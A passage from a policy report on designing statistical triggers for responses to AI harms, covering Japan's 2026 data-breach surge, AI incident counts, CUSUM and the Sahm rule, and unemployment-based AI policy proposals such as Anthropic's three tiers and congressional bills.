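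Some kinds of loss follow a power law, in which the chance of a loss larger than x is proportional to x^(−α). If α is 2 or less, the variance is infinite and the usual standard error no longer applies. With an α of 1.5, halving the typical error in an average takes eight times as much data instead of the usual four. If α is 1 or less, the average doesn't converge, however much data is collected. For harms like these, a single event above a stated size, or its warning signs, would be a better policy trigger than an average.

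### Japan's surge in data breaches

Frequent harms are much easier to monitor. In Japan, companies must report a personal data leak within three to five days of discovering it, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The table's monthly counts of leaks through unauthorised access come from *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), by Japan's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission.

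| Month in 2026 | Reports | Reports a day | Leaks affecting over 1 million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 | 6 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 | 0 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 | 1 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 | 2 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 | 5 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 | 5 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 | 22 |

If reports were independent, September's daily count would have a standard deviation of about 3 around its average of 10. October's average of 52 a day is 13 standard deviations above September's, so one day at that rate would have been enough to show the jump.

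The reports are not independent, however. *Double Trouble* notes that an attack on one cloud provider can affect many of its customers, and according to the regulator's notes, a company and its contractor may both report the same leak. If every attack produced ten reports, the daily variation would be about √10 times larger. October's average day would still be about four standard deviations above September's, so the jump would be noticeable within a day or two at most.

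Clustering matters more for the earlier, slower rise. July's count was already significantly higher than the spring's if reports are independent, but if each attack produced ten reports, the rise would not have become significant until September. A count of large leaks alone would have taken even longer to show the rise, because there were fewer large leaks in September than in April.

One attack can distort a whole year's figures. Leaks involving Japan's national identity numbers rose from 334 cases in one fiscal year to 2,052 in the next, and the regulator attributed the increase to a breach at a single provider of personnel software (The Japan Times, 2025). *Cybersecurity 2025* (Kudo, Konno and Inukai, 2025) records an earlier spike in unauthorised access, with 1,087 reports from July to September 2024. That is about 360 a month, more than in September 2026. The two series may define the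 category differently, but a trigger set at 300 a month could have fired two years early.

The average size of a leak would be a poor trigger here too. Leaks affected about 260 million people between April and mid-October, counting some people more than once, or roughly 146,000 for each report that gave a size. Yet 94 percent of those reports involved 100,000 people or fewer. The 41 largest accounted for at least 95 million people. One more leak affecting 50 million people would have raised the average by almost a fifth.

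The figures also leave out finance and telecommunications companies, which report to other agencies. They are preliminary, and 197 of October's 830 reports did not yet include the number of people affected.

Officials responded before the public could see any of these counts. A minister warned people about the leaks on 6 October, and ministries met two days later to pool their information, according to ScanNetSecurity's *今後も同種のサイバー攻撃続く恐れ 標的調査や侵害にAI使用の可能性* (2026). The regulator then released preliminary statistics for the first time. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) reported that the government promised a package of emergency measures on 30 October. A trigger fixed in advance could have fired in early October, but only if the regulator had been tallying reports daily and the law had specified the response.

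### How investigators linked the attacks to AI

The breach reports show how many leaks happened but not whether the attackers used AI. Kazuhiro Nakanishi of the internet company Akamai told ITmedia NEWS that outsiders cannot establish this for any single incident. He still thought it unnatural to assume that attackers were not using AI, because many of the attacks combined several minor weaknesses, which AI does far better than people (*止まらない不正アクセス、背景にAIの“超高速攻撃”か 識者「使われていない方が不自然」*, 2026).

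The security company GMO Cybersecurity first inferred AI use from victims' logs, then found more direct evidence on a server behind some of the attacks. The server contained Artex, an AI system that searches for weaknesses and exploits them on its own. Attacks from that server had targeted about 20 Japanese companies, nine of them in the same industry. Investigators later found six similar servers, according to GMO Cybersecurity's *相次ぐ不正アクセスの攻撃元の多くがAIであることを確認* (2026). Eight of the companies that GMO Cybersecurity identified as targets had announced leaks in September or October.

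This is good evidence that attackers used AI against Japanese companies, but it does not show how much of the surge AI caused. The investigators found only eight companies, compared with 1,133 reports between 1 September and 16 October. They found the eight by following one group's servers, so the sample is not representative. GMO Cybersecurity also sells protection against such attacks. Japan's National Cybersecurity Office judged on 26 October that attackers had probably used AI to find targets and break in, but ScanNetSecurity's account gives no estimate of how many did.

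A government could estimate the share by investigating a random sample of breaches. With 100 investigations, the 95 percent confidence interval would extend at most about 10 percentage points either side of the estimate. That would be precise enough to distinguish a surge mostly due to AI from one in which AI played a small part, if investigators could recognise AI use from the logs.

Britain's evidence is less precise because it includes no count. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) says that on 24 November the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Three weeks earlier, officials had warned that AI was uncovering more and more software vulnerabilities, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months,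 warns cyber chief*). The public statement therefore came roughly two to three months after the rise began, even though the NCSC specialises in detecting attacks.

The NCSC could link these attacks to AI partly because the tools are "noisy", meaning easy to detect. It warns that future tools may be stealthier. If so, the number of attacks identified as AI-assisted could fall while the real number rose. The agency also found that the attacks exploited no new kinds of weakness and that ordinary good security would prevent nearly all of them. As with income support for people who lose their jobs, a trigger for emergency security help could therefore count all breaches, whatever their cause.

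### Why incident totals mislead

The two best-known counts of AI incidents rely on the media. The AI Incident Database had reached incident number 1618 by the end of July 2026. It recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford AI Index figures quoted by the consultancy RockCyber. However, Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that the database keeps adding incidents to past years.

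The database added 148 incidents between May and July, after 109 in the previous three months and 108 in the three months before that. If the incidents are treated as independent events, the rise from 109 to 148 is statistically significant, at 2.4 standard errors. But Atherton, who edits the roundups, had searched for older incidents in Kosovo after noticing manipulated media around an election there. At least 15 of the 148 came from Kosovo. Without them the rise is only 1.5 standard errors and no longer significant, so one editor's search could have set off a policy trigger. Atherton warns against reading such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

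Incidents can also enter the database long after they happen. The same batch includes 11 incidents involving chatbots and self-harm, violence or similar risks. At least eight of them happened in July 2025 or earlier, ten months or more before they were added. A sudden increase in this category would partly reflect what happened a year before.

The OECD's count is much larger because software compiles it from the news. According to OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor uses a service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 17,629 incidents and hazards (things that could plausibly lead to harm) in mid-September 2026, 18,935 on 10 November and about 19,660 by 5 December. The daily rate of new entries rose from about 23 before 10 November to about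 29 after it, an increase far too large to be chance.

But many entries describe no harm. Of the eight most recent on 5 December, five were hazards, including a speech by the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service and an investor's warning about human extinction. Another recorded a romance scam that bank staff stopped before the victim lost any money. A fall in the price of Bitcoin the day before appeared twice, under slightly different headlines. More speeches about AI risk in a given month would raise this total even if nobody was hurt.

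The monitor also reports that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, although the total keeps rising. Neither trend shows whether AI is becoming more dangerous to use, because that requires dividing incidents by a measure of use, such as the number of users or, for robotaxis, the miles driven. If AI use triples and incidents double, incidents per use fall by a third, but twice as many people are harmed. Policymakers should therefore use the total to trigger help for victims and the rate per use to trigger a product recall.

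### Legal duties to report

Compulsory reporting reduces the dependence on journalists, but it can also raise the number of reported incidents when harm hasn't increased. If developers disclosed 30 percent of incidents voluntarily and a law raised this to 90 percent, the count would triple without any additional harm. Legislators could keep this jump from triggering a policy by collecting a year or two of reports under the new rules before setting a threshold.

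Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They have 15 days to report, or 24 hours to notify an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow and covers, for example, a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. The office will publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027. If there are only a few such incidents a year, detecting a doubling could take several years, so the individual reports will be more useful than the annual total.

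Since 2 August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce this a year later. A separate reporting duty covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, and applies to incidents that include serious harm to health and breaches of fundamental rights. The EU has postponed its main rules for these systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The number of incidents reported in Europe will therefore probably jump when those rules begin to apply, for reasons unrelated to safety. European figures will also not be comparable with California's, because the two laws require different incidents to be reported.

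### Suicide and chatbots

Some harms might appear first in health statistics, for example if chatbots made more people suicidal. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted 48,344 US suicides in 2018, 47,511 in 2019, 45,979 in 2020, 48,183 in 2021, 49,476 in 2022 and 49,316 in 2023. It published the final 2023 figures in December 2024, almost two years after the first deaths they include. Provisional figures appear within months, but they can be incomplete because coroners often need time to decide whether a death was suicide.

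If chance were the only source of variation, a year-to-year change of about 900 deaths would be detectable with 80 percent power. Actual yearly changes were typically about 3 percent, several times larger than chance would produce, because the pandemic, the economy and many other things also affect suicide. If this variation is treated as noise, the minimum detectable change is about 8 percent, or roughly 4,000 deaths. Five yearly changes are too few to estimate the noise well, so the true minimum could be considerably higher.

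Suppose 100 million Americans use chatbots regularly and have the same suicide rate as everyone else. About 14,600 of them would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect. Chatbots would have to raise that number by more than a quarter before the increase was reliably detectable in the national total. Because thousands of users would die by suicide anyway, a list of such deaths cannot establish that chatbots raise the risk, however long it grows.

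Surveys can examine milder conditions sooner. For *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (2026), Perlis and colleagues surveyed about 21,000 people in spring 2025 and found that those who used AI every day had roughly 30 percent higher odds of at least moderate depressive symptoms. The sample is large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation, but each person was surveyed only once. People who are already depressed may turn to chatbots more often, which would produce the same association. Following the same people for several years would help distinguish this from AI use contributing to depression, but would take longer.

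Individual cases can provide a different kind of evidence, because chatbots leave a written record. If a log shows that a chatbot encouraged someone to hurt themselves, a regulator can require the company to fix that behaviour without first proving that national suicides have risen. Aviation authorities similarly investigate each crash instead of waiting for a significant change in the accident rate. To do the same with chatbots, investigators would need a legal right to see the logs, and companies would have to keep them.

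## Setting a threshold: false alarms against delay

The usual 5 percent false-alarm rate applies to a single test, but a policy trigger involves a new test every month. If AI has no effect and each month's error is independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in two years is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71 percent. With ten independent indicators, a false alarm is more likely than not within two months.

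A government could make each test stricter. Keeping the total false-alarm rate over 24 months near 5 percent requires a rate of about 0.2 percent per test, which raises the threshold from 1.96 to about 3.1 standard errors. The minimum detectable effect in any one month then grows by about 40 percent. This approach also wastes information, because the trigger would stay off even after ten months in a row just below the threshold, which together would be strong evidence of a change.

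### Accumulating evidence with CUSUM

The statistician E. S. Page proposed a better method in 1954, called CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"). Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, explain how it works:

1. Give each new figure a score, which is positive if the figure is more likely after a change than before it, and negative otherwise.
2. Add the score to a running total. If the total falls below zero, reset it to zero.
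3. Raise an alarm when the total reaches a fixed limit.

The reset prevents years of good figures from hiding a recent deterioration. For data that follow a bell curve, the score is

score = (shift / variance) × (x − shift/2)

where x is how far the figure is above its normal level, and the shift is the size of change that the rule is looking for.

Massenkoff and McCrory tracked the gap in unemployment between workers exposed and unexposed to AI. Suppose this gap typically varies by 0.5 percentage points from month to month, and a government wants to detect a lasting rise of 0.5 points. The variance is 0.25, so the score is 2 × (x − 0.25). The table applies this score to eight months of invented data, with a limit of 4.8.

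| Month | Gap above normal | Score | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | +0.7 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.9 | +1.3 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 1.1 | +1.7 | 3.6 |
| 7 | 0.7 | +0.9 | 4.5 |
| 8 | 0.8 | +1.1 | 5.6 |

CUSUM raises an alarm in month 8. None of the eight figures reaches the 1.5-point gap that the stricter monthly test requires.

### How long detection takes

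A rule applied to the data indefinitely will eventually give a false alarm, so a fixed false-alarm rate doesn't describe it well. Statisticians instead use the mean time between false alarms, which *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) defines as the average number of observations before a rule raises an alarm when nothing has changed. Because false alarms come at roughly random times, a rule with a mean of ten years still has about an 18 percent chance of giving one in the first two years.

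In 1971 the mathematician Gary Lorden worked out how this choice affects the delay in the worst case, when the change begins while the running total is at zero:

delay ≈ ln(mean time between false alarms) / information per observation

For data that follow a bell curve,

information per observation = shift² / (2 × variance)

If the government accepts one false alarm every ten years, the mean time between false alarms is 120 months. The natural logarithm of 120 is 4.8, which is also the limit in the example. A lasting rise of 1 point provides 1/0.5 = 2 units of information a month, so detection takes about 4.8/2 = 2.4 months. A rise of 0.5 points takes about 10 months to detect, and a rise of 0.25 points takes about 38. Waiting for the figures to be published adds about three weeks.

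Halving the size of the shift quadruples the detection delay, whereas reducing false alarms from one every ten years to one every hundred lengthens it by just under half. That reduction adds about one month to the delay for a 1-point rise, but 18 months for a quarter-point rise.

Lorden showed that when false alarms are rare, no other rule can do much better than CUSUM by this measure, and in 1986 George Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal. A government therefore cannot avoid these delays with a better formula unless it also finds better data. The proof assumes that observations are independent and that their distributions before and after the change are known.

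Lorden's formula sets the limit higher than necessary for detecting small shifts. A limit of 4.8 guarantees a mean of at least ten years between false alarms, but when the rule is designed to detect a quarter-point rise, the actual mean is about 140 years. If the government lowers the limit until false alarms come once every ten years on average, the delay in detecting a quarter-point rise falls from 38 months to about 16. The delay falls from 10 months to about 6 for a half-point rise and hardly changes for a 1-point rise.

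### Persistence requirements and moving averages

Legislators may prefer a rule that is easier to explain than CUSUM, such as one that fires when the figure stays high for two months in a row. The table compares three rules that each give one false alarm every ten years, using the same monthly noise of 0.5 points.

| Rule | Months to detect 1 point | 0.5 points | 0.25 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month at least 1.2 points above normal | 2.9 | 12 | 34 |
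| Two months in a row at least 0.65 points above normal | 3.1 | 10 | 27 |
| CUSUM designed for a 0.5-point rise | 2.6 | 6 | 17 |

Requiring a second month lets the government nearly halve the threshold, so the rule detects small rises sooner but large ones slightly later. CUSUM is faster in every case, but for large rises the difference is small enough that the simple rules' clarity may justify the extra delay.

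A moving average also combines several months of data, but its window has a fixed length. A three-month average responds quickly to a large rise. A twelve-month average is better at detecting a small rise, but it responds more slowly to a large one because it still includes months from before the rise. CUSUM adjusts its window automatically, because its total includes only data since the last reset.

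### Gradual rises and correlated errors

AI is more likely to raise unemployment gradually than in one step, and the early months of a gradual rise contain very little information. If the gap grows by a steady amount each month, Lorden's approach gives roughly

months to detect ≈ ∛(6 × variance × ln(mean time between false alarms) / monthly growth²)

A gap that grows by 0.05 points a month would take about 14 months to detect, even with a rule designed for that exact pace. By then the gap would have reached 0.7 points, or about 300,000 people if the exposed group is a quarter of the labour force. A sudden rise of 0.7 points would take about five months to detect.

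Errors in neighbouring months are also correlated, partly because the CPS samples overlap. If the correlation is 0.5 and fades steadily, the adjustment used earlier for productivity triples the data needed. Detecting a half-point rise would then take about 29 months by Lorden's formula, rather than 10. If the government ignores the correlation and leaves the limit unchanged, it will get more false alarms instead. Persistence requirements are especially affected, because a sample that happens to include too many unemployed people one month will probably do so again the next.

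### The Sahm rule

The best-known real trigger of this kind is the Sahm rule. Claudia Sahm, then an economist at the Federal Reserve, designed it to start automatic payments to households early in a recession. As Sahm (2019) explains in *Direct Stimulus Payments to Individuals*, the rule fires when

3-month average unemployment rate − its lowest value in the previous 12 months ≥ 0.5 points

This is also one of the three conditions in the 2025 unemployment bill. Sahm used a change in the unemployment rate instead of a fixed level because the rate normal for a healthy economy shifts over the decades.

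The table shows when the rule would have fired in five recessions, using the data available at the time, and when the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) committee that dates US recessions announced each one (Michaillat 2025, *Learning to Detect Recessions from Pseudo-out-of-sample Tests*).

| Recession began | Sahm rule | NBER announcement |
|---|---|---|
| February 1980 | April 1980 | June 1980 |
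| August 1981 | November 1981 | January 1982 |
| August 1990 | November 1990 | April 1991 |
| April 2001 | June 2001 | November 2001 |
| January 2008 | April 2008 | December 2008 |

On average, the Sahm rule identified recessions more than four months before the committee did. The committee deliberately waits until it is confident that it will not have to change its mind. More elaborate methods have sometimes done much worse than the rule. In August 2008, more than seven months into the Great Recession, one model based on bond yields put the probability of a recession at 0.1 percent.

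However, the rule's record is partly due to how Sahm chose the threshold. *Has the Recession Started?* (Michaillat and Saez, 2024) reports that 0.5 points is the lowest threshold that would have given no false alarms between 1960 and 2022. The rise in unemployment came right up to it in June 2003, when there was no recession. The rule works poorly on data from before 1960.

Michaillat and Saez tried to make the rule faster by adding job vacancies. Their version uses the smaller of the rise in unemployment and the fall in the vacancy rate, so it triggers only when both reach the threshold. The two series rarely give a misleading signal at the same time, which let them lower the threshold to 0.3 points. On past data, this cut the average delay from 2.1 months to 0.8. An AI trigger could similarly combine unemployment among exposed workers with hiring in exposed occupations, and use a lower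 threshold for each.

### The signal of July 2024

In July 2024 the unemployment rate rose from 4.1 to 4.3 percent and the Sahm rule fired, with a reading of 0.53. Sahm said she did not think the US was in a recession (Daniel, 2024, *This recession indicator is flashing red*). She pointed out that 420,000 people had entered the labour force that month and that recent immigration could be raising the unemployment rate. Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, had already dismissed the rule as a "statistical regularity".

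The reading was also very close to the threshold. The official version uses unemployment rates rounded to one decimal place. Michaillat and Saez found that with unrounded rates, July's reading was 0.49 and the rule did not trigger until August, when the reading was 0.54. Legislators who adopt such a rule therefore have to specify how to round the figures.

The reading fell to 0.43 by October and 0.27 by February 2025, according to FRED's *Real-time Sahm Rule Recession Indicator*. The NBER never declared a recession. The version that uses vacancies had also signaled a recession, because the same slowdown affected both series. EconoTimes reported in *US recession gauges show no alarms across four measures in November* (2026) that the Sahm reading was zero by mid-November 2026.

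The signal was a false alarm about a recession, but it looks better as a warning about jobs. In *A Year With No Jobs* (2026), Sahm expected revised payroll figures to show that hiring had weakened from the summer of 2024 and that the US had added almost no jobs in 2025. The signal would therefore have been a fairly good reason to help people looking for work.

The episode also shows that a rule with a perfect record can still fail. Michaillat built almost 96,000 indicators from unemployment and vacancies, and looked for rules that identified every recession since 1929 without a false alarm. Of the 1,521 rules with a perfect record through 2021, about a third gave a false alarm during the 2023–24 slowdown. He also compared 34 methods of choosing among such rules by testing each on later events. The seven methods that favoured only the earliest warnings performed worst. The best method was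 to choose the rule that reached certainty soonest, rather than the one that gave the earliest warning.

*Recession Detection in Japan using Labor Market Data* (2026) finds a related trade-off. Among the best rules with no false alarms or misses, those that signaled earlier were less consistent in their timing. The most consistent rule detected recessions almost exactly on time on average, but its timing typically varied by 2.7 months.

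For AI, a more serious weakness of the Sahm rule is that it cannot detect a slow rise in unemployment. If unemployment climbs steadily, the reading settles at 12 times the monthly increase. A rise of 0.05 points a month would trigger the rule after 11 months, but a rise of 0.04 points never would. After five years at the slower pace, unemployment would be 2.4 points higher, with about 4 million more people out of work. Something similar has already happened on a smaller scale. Sahm wrote in early 2026 that unemployment had risen by nearly a point over three years, and the reading was only 0.35.

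Measuring the rise from a fixed starting point would solve this problem, but the trigger would then also respond to slow changes that have nothing to do with AI, such as an ageing workforce. A government could use the Sahm rule for sudden rises and a higher threshold for the total rise since a fixed date.

### Extended Benefits

The US already has a permanent trigger for longer unemployment benefits. Since 1970, the Extended Benefits programme has offered additional weeks of payments, now 13 or 20, in states with high unemployment. States have to pay 13 weeks when two conditions hold, according to the Hawaii Department of Labor and Industrial Relations:

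insured unemployment rate over 13 weeks ≥ 5 percent

and

that rate ≥ 1.2 × its average in the same weeks of the previous two years

States can also adopt an optional trigger based on the total unemployment rate. The rate must average at least 6.5 percent over three months and be at least 10 percent higher than in the same period of either of the previous two years. At 8 percent, workers can receive the full 20 weeks.

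The comparison with earlier years, or "look-back", is meant to limit the programme to times when unemployment is rising, but it also ends the programme when unemployment is high and stable. If a state's rate jumps from 5 to 9 percent and stays there, the optional trigger switches off after about two years, because the rate is no longer higher than in either of the two previous years. During the long recovery from the Great Recession, Congress temporarily let states look back three years instead of two, and later extended that option to the end of 2013 (Congressional Research Service, 2013).

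The insured rate has a different fault because it counts only people on regular benefits. Workers who use those up and move to Extended Benefits drop out of the rate that determines whether the programme continues. California Policy Lab's *Why Extended UI Benefits Turned Off Early in 33 States* (2021) warns that this could happen in any severe recession, since long-term unemployment tends to grow after the first wave of layoffs.

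The U.S. Department of Labor's *Trigger Notice No. 2020* (2020) shows how this worked during the pandemic. In October 2020, California was still offering the 20 weeks of extended benefits it had introduced on 7 June, three months after the recession began. In Alabama, the programme had ended on 26 September. The insured unemployment rate there had fallen to 2.6 percent. Total unemployment was still 6.7 percent, more than twice the rate a year earlier and high enough to meet the optional trigger, but Alabama had presumably not adopted that trigger.

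As a result, Congress has usually had to step in. It has temporarily expanded unemployment insurance nine times, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, which says Extended Benefits played an "exceedingly limited role" because of its triggers. Congress created one such temporary programme in 2008 and amended it eleven times, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Extending Unemployment Compensation Benefits During Recessions*.

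### When to switch off

A change in unemployment is a good signal for starting help but a bad one for ending it. The Sahm reading returns to zero about a year after unemployment stops rising, even if millions of people are still out of work. Sahm therefore used a level to end her proposed payments. After a severe recession they would continue each year until unemployment was no more than 2 points above its starting level, and shrink as it fell. For example, if unemployment had gone from 5 to 10 percent and then back to 9, the payment would be

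(9 − 5 − 2) / (10 − 5 − 2) = 2/3 of the first year's amount

The choice of level greatly affects how many states offer longer unemployment benefits. The Economic Policy Institute counted the states that did not offer them after the Great Recession but would have under different switch-off levels. A switch-off at 6 percent unemployment would have added 27 states in 2014 and 7 in 2016, while a switch-off at 5 percent would have added 37 and 21.

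Setting the switch-off threshold below the switch-on threshold also stops random error from turning a policy on and off repeatedly. If benefits started at 6.5 percent and stopped at 5.5, a state near 6.5 would keep them despite small monthly changes. But the gap also prolongs false alarms, so an expensive policy needs a date on which it expires unless renewed.

### Letting costs set the threshold

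Nothing about AI or the labour market makes one false alarm every ten years the right number. It depends on what a false alarm costs compared with a month of delay. If real changes are rare, and Lorden's formula gives the delay, the total expected cost is lowest when

mean time between false alarms = (cost of a false alarm × information per month) / (chance of a real change per month × cost of a month's delay)

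Suppose the gap rises by half a point once every 20 years on average, a chance of 1 in 240 each month. If each month of delay costs $1 billion and a false alarm costs $2 billion, the best mean time between false alarms is 2 × 0.5 × 240 / 1, or 240 months. If a false alarm costs only $200 million, the best mean time is 24 months, and the delay falls from about 11 months to 6. These figures are only a rough guide, because nobody knows how often AI will cause such a rise. But the best threshold depends on the cost of a false alarm, so a single threshold should not govern every policy.

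A false alarm does little harm if the government can easily reverse the action it triggers. An extra survey or official review costs little and can be stopped at any time, so a government should accept frequent false alarms in order to start early. A limit on deploying AI could cost companies and their customers a lot, and lifting it would not restore the lost time. A government should therefore require stronger evidence before imposing one, unless the harm it would prevent is also very large or permanent.

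Sahm's payments fall between these cases. She proposed spending 0.7 percent of gross domestic product in the first year, which would have been about $200 billion in 2024. Households would have received the money during a hiring slump, so some of it would have been useful, but it would have added to the federal deficit.

### Political support and graduated responses

Frequent false alarms could also weaken political support for a policy. If real half-point rises come every 20 years and false alarms every ten, two out of three alarms are false. Legislators who have funded payments after two false alarms may repeal the trigger before it is needed. The July 2024 signal drew objections even though no automatic payments existed. Reason, a libertarian magazine, approved of Congress not having adopted such payments, because the government was already heavily in debt and Sahm herself thought the alarm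 might be false. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, criticised bills that would have paid out large stimulus benefits under the unemployment conditions of the time.

This is a good argument against attaching an expensive policy to a sensitive trigger. It is weaker against a response that grows with the evidence. Michaillat and Saez's rule has a second threshold at 0.8 points, the highest value that would still have caught every recession from 1960 to 2022. Between 0.3 and 0.8, the estimated probability of a recession rises steadily from 0 to 100 percent. In August 2024 it was

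(0.54 − 0.30) / (0.80 − 0.30) = 48 percent

A payment on the same scale would have been about half the full amount, halving the cost of the false alarm. Rounding would also matter less. If the scale applied to the Sahm reading, the two versions of July's reading would have led to payments of 46 and 38 percent of the full amount instead of all or nothing. Employ America's *Even if Sahm Rules Might Not Be Right This Time* similarly argues that people focus too much on whether a reading is just above or below 0.5.

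Some actions cannot be scaled this way, but a government can still take them in stages. Sahm suggested that Congress could settle the size of the payments and prepare the systems in advance, then, once the trigger fired, vote on whether to send the money. The vote could cause delay, but it would give legislators a chance to stop a false alarm, and the preparation would save time. In 2008, the tax authority estimated that it needed 60 days to program its systems after Congress had settled the details.

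The stages of an AI trigger could have different false-alarm rates. A government might start a review at a threshold that gives one false alarm every two years, pay benefits at one that gives a false alarm every ten, and restrict AI at one that gives a false alarm every fifty. By Lorden's formula, a half-point rise in the gap would trigger these stages after about 6, 10 and 13 months, so restrictions would come only about half a year after the review started. A quarter-point rise would trigger them after about 25, 38 and 51 months, so restrictions would come about two years after the review started.

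## Policies triggered by the unemployment rate

Anthropic and several members of Congress have proposed responses to AI job losses that depend on the ordinary unemployment rate. Their thresholds range from 5 percent to about 10 percent, a difference of roughly 8.5 million unemployed people in the United States.

### Anthropic's three tiers

The Economic Policy Framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June groups its proposals by how high unemployment rises.

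| Tier | Unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 5 percent | Investment accounts for everyone, wage insurance, easier occupational licensing, tax credits for firms that retrain and keep staff, training grants, better job matching |
| 2 | About 10 percent | Longer unemployment benefits, aid for workers in hard-hit industries, monthly payments to people who have used up their benefits or cannot find a first job |
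| 3 | Above historical peaks | Lasting income support, new taxes and ways of sharing AI's gains, more public spending on work such as care and teaching |

Tier 1 policies hardly need a trigger, because Anthropic thinks they make sense now in almost any scenario. It acknowledges that the evidence for some of them is weak. One example is wage insurance, which tops up the income of displaced workers who take a lower-paid job. A US study found that it raised employment enough to pay for itself, but studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging.

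At Tier 2 levels, Anthropic would also support regulations and incentives to manage how fast firms displace workers. It wants them to apply to every firm, because a firm that slowed displacement alone would lose business to the others. Anthropic does not describe the regulations, and its shorter summary, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, gives only incentives as an example.

Tier 3 is vaguer. Anthropic lists candidate policies such as a tax on AI use, a basic income and a national fund that invests in AI, but is not ready to recommend any of them. "Historical peaks" in unemployment could mean the 14.8 percent of April 2020, the highest monthly rate since the official series began in 1948, or the roughly 25 percent that economists estimate for the Great Depression. The difference between the two rates is about 17 million unemployed people.

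Anthropic chose unemployment as the main trigger because people understand it, the government measures it regularly and it directly reflects the health of the labour market. Anthropic argues that if growth and unemployment both accelerate, high unemployment is the "single strongest signal" that much of society is not sharing in the gains. Because people may keep their jobs while their pay and security get worse, Anthropic also wants governments to watch labour force participation, underemployment, wages and labour's share of national income.

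None of these secondary signals has a threshold. Fortune (2026) reports that labour's share had already fallen to a record low of 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, although the economist Gregory Daco thinks the productivity gains behind this largely predate the AI boom. Unemployment was still in the Tier 1 range, and the framework has no rule for what to do when the signals conflict. It also doesn't specify how many months the rate must stay high, when the measures should end, or what to do at 7 or 8 percent.

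### What OpenAI left unspecified

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) proposes "adaptive safety nets", among other policies. The government would first make sure existing programmes, such as unemployment insurance and food assistance, could cope with many more people. It would then create cash payments, training and wage insurance that expand automatically when "AI-driven disruption exceeds defined thresholds", as OpenAI's summary, *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, puts it.

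The summary does not specify an indicator, a threshold, or who would choose them. OpenAI's public policy agenda (2026), published in June, mentions adaptive safety nets again but still gives no threshold. OpenAI describes its ideas as "early and exploratory", so the gaps are understandable, but legislators would have to fill them before writing a law.

The plan's hardest term to define may be "AI-driven", since economists still cannot say how much of the weakness in young workers' employment AI has caused. The Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* objects to a related part of the plan, temporary help for workers in industries that lose jobs. It compares this help to Trade Adjustment Assistance, a former US programme with restrictive eligibility rules, and argues that Congress should help all unemployed workers, whether or not they can prove that they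 lost their jobs to AI. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* also favours repairing unemployment insurance for everyone.

### Bills with a numerical threshold

Early bills on AI and jobs mostly aimed to collect data or train workers. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* counts six such bills between March 2025 and March 2026, and recommends that Congress also design policies it can scale with AI's effects. Some politicians have proposed such policies without specifying a numerical threshold. Alex Bores, a candidate for the House in New York, proposed a dividend that would start "if and when AI meaningfully displaces American workers", according to Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026).

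At least four bills or planned bills specify a rate. Two would lengthen unemployment benefits: the Wyden bill, which has an 8.5 percent threshold, and the *UI Modernization and Recession Readiness Act* (2025). The 2025 bill's half-point national trigger can switch off only once the average rate has fallen for at least two months in a row and is below 5.5 percent, according to the text on Congress.wiki. This would keep help available while unemployment was high but no longer rising.

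Senator Brian Schatz planned a bill that would start "an automatic, whole of government response" if unemployment exceeded 5.5 percent for two quarters, according to Axios' *Schatz plots AI jobs bills* (2026). Regulators and grant programmes would then have to prioritise employment in their decisions.

The *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), which Representative Greg Casar and two other House Democrats introduced in August, would tax large AI companies and spend the money on creating jobs. According to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026), a company would pay 2 percent of the value of its tokens (the small units of text that AI models process) or 3 percent of its revenue from AI services, whichever was higher. These rates would rise as unemployment increased above 5 percent. According to PolicyRisk's summary, the bill measures unemployment using U-4, an official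 rate that also counts discouraged workers, who want a job but have stopped looking because they think there are none for them.

A tax that rises gradually with unemployment doesn't switch on at a single threshold, so a small error in the measured unemployment rate should matter less. But an ordinary recession would also raise the tax, even if nobody had lost a job to AI. Serena Booth, a computer scientist who supports the bill, argues in a statement from the Office of Representative Greg Casar that the tax will raise little if AI does not replace millions of jobs. That seems doubtful because the basic rate applies even when unemployment is low, so a company with $50 billion in AI revenue would owe at least $1.5 billion.

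### When each rule would have fired in 2008 and 2009

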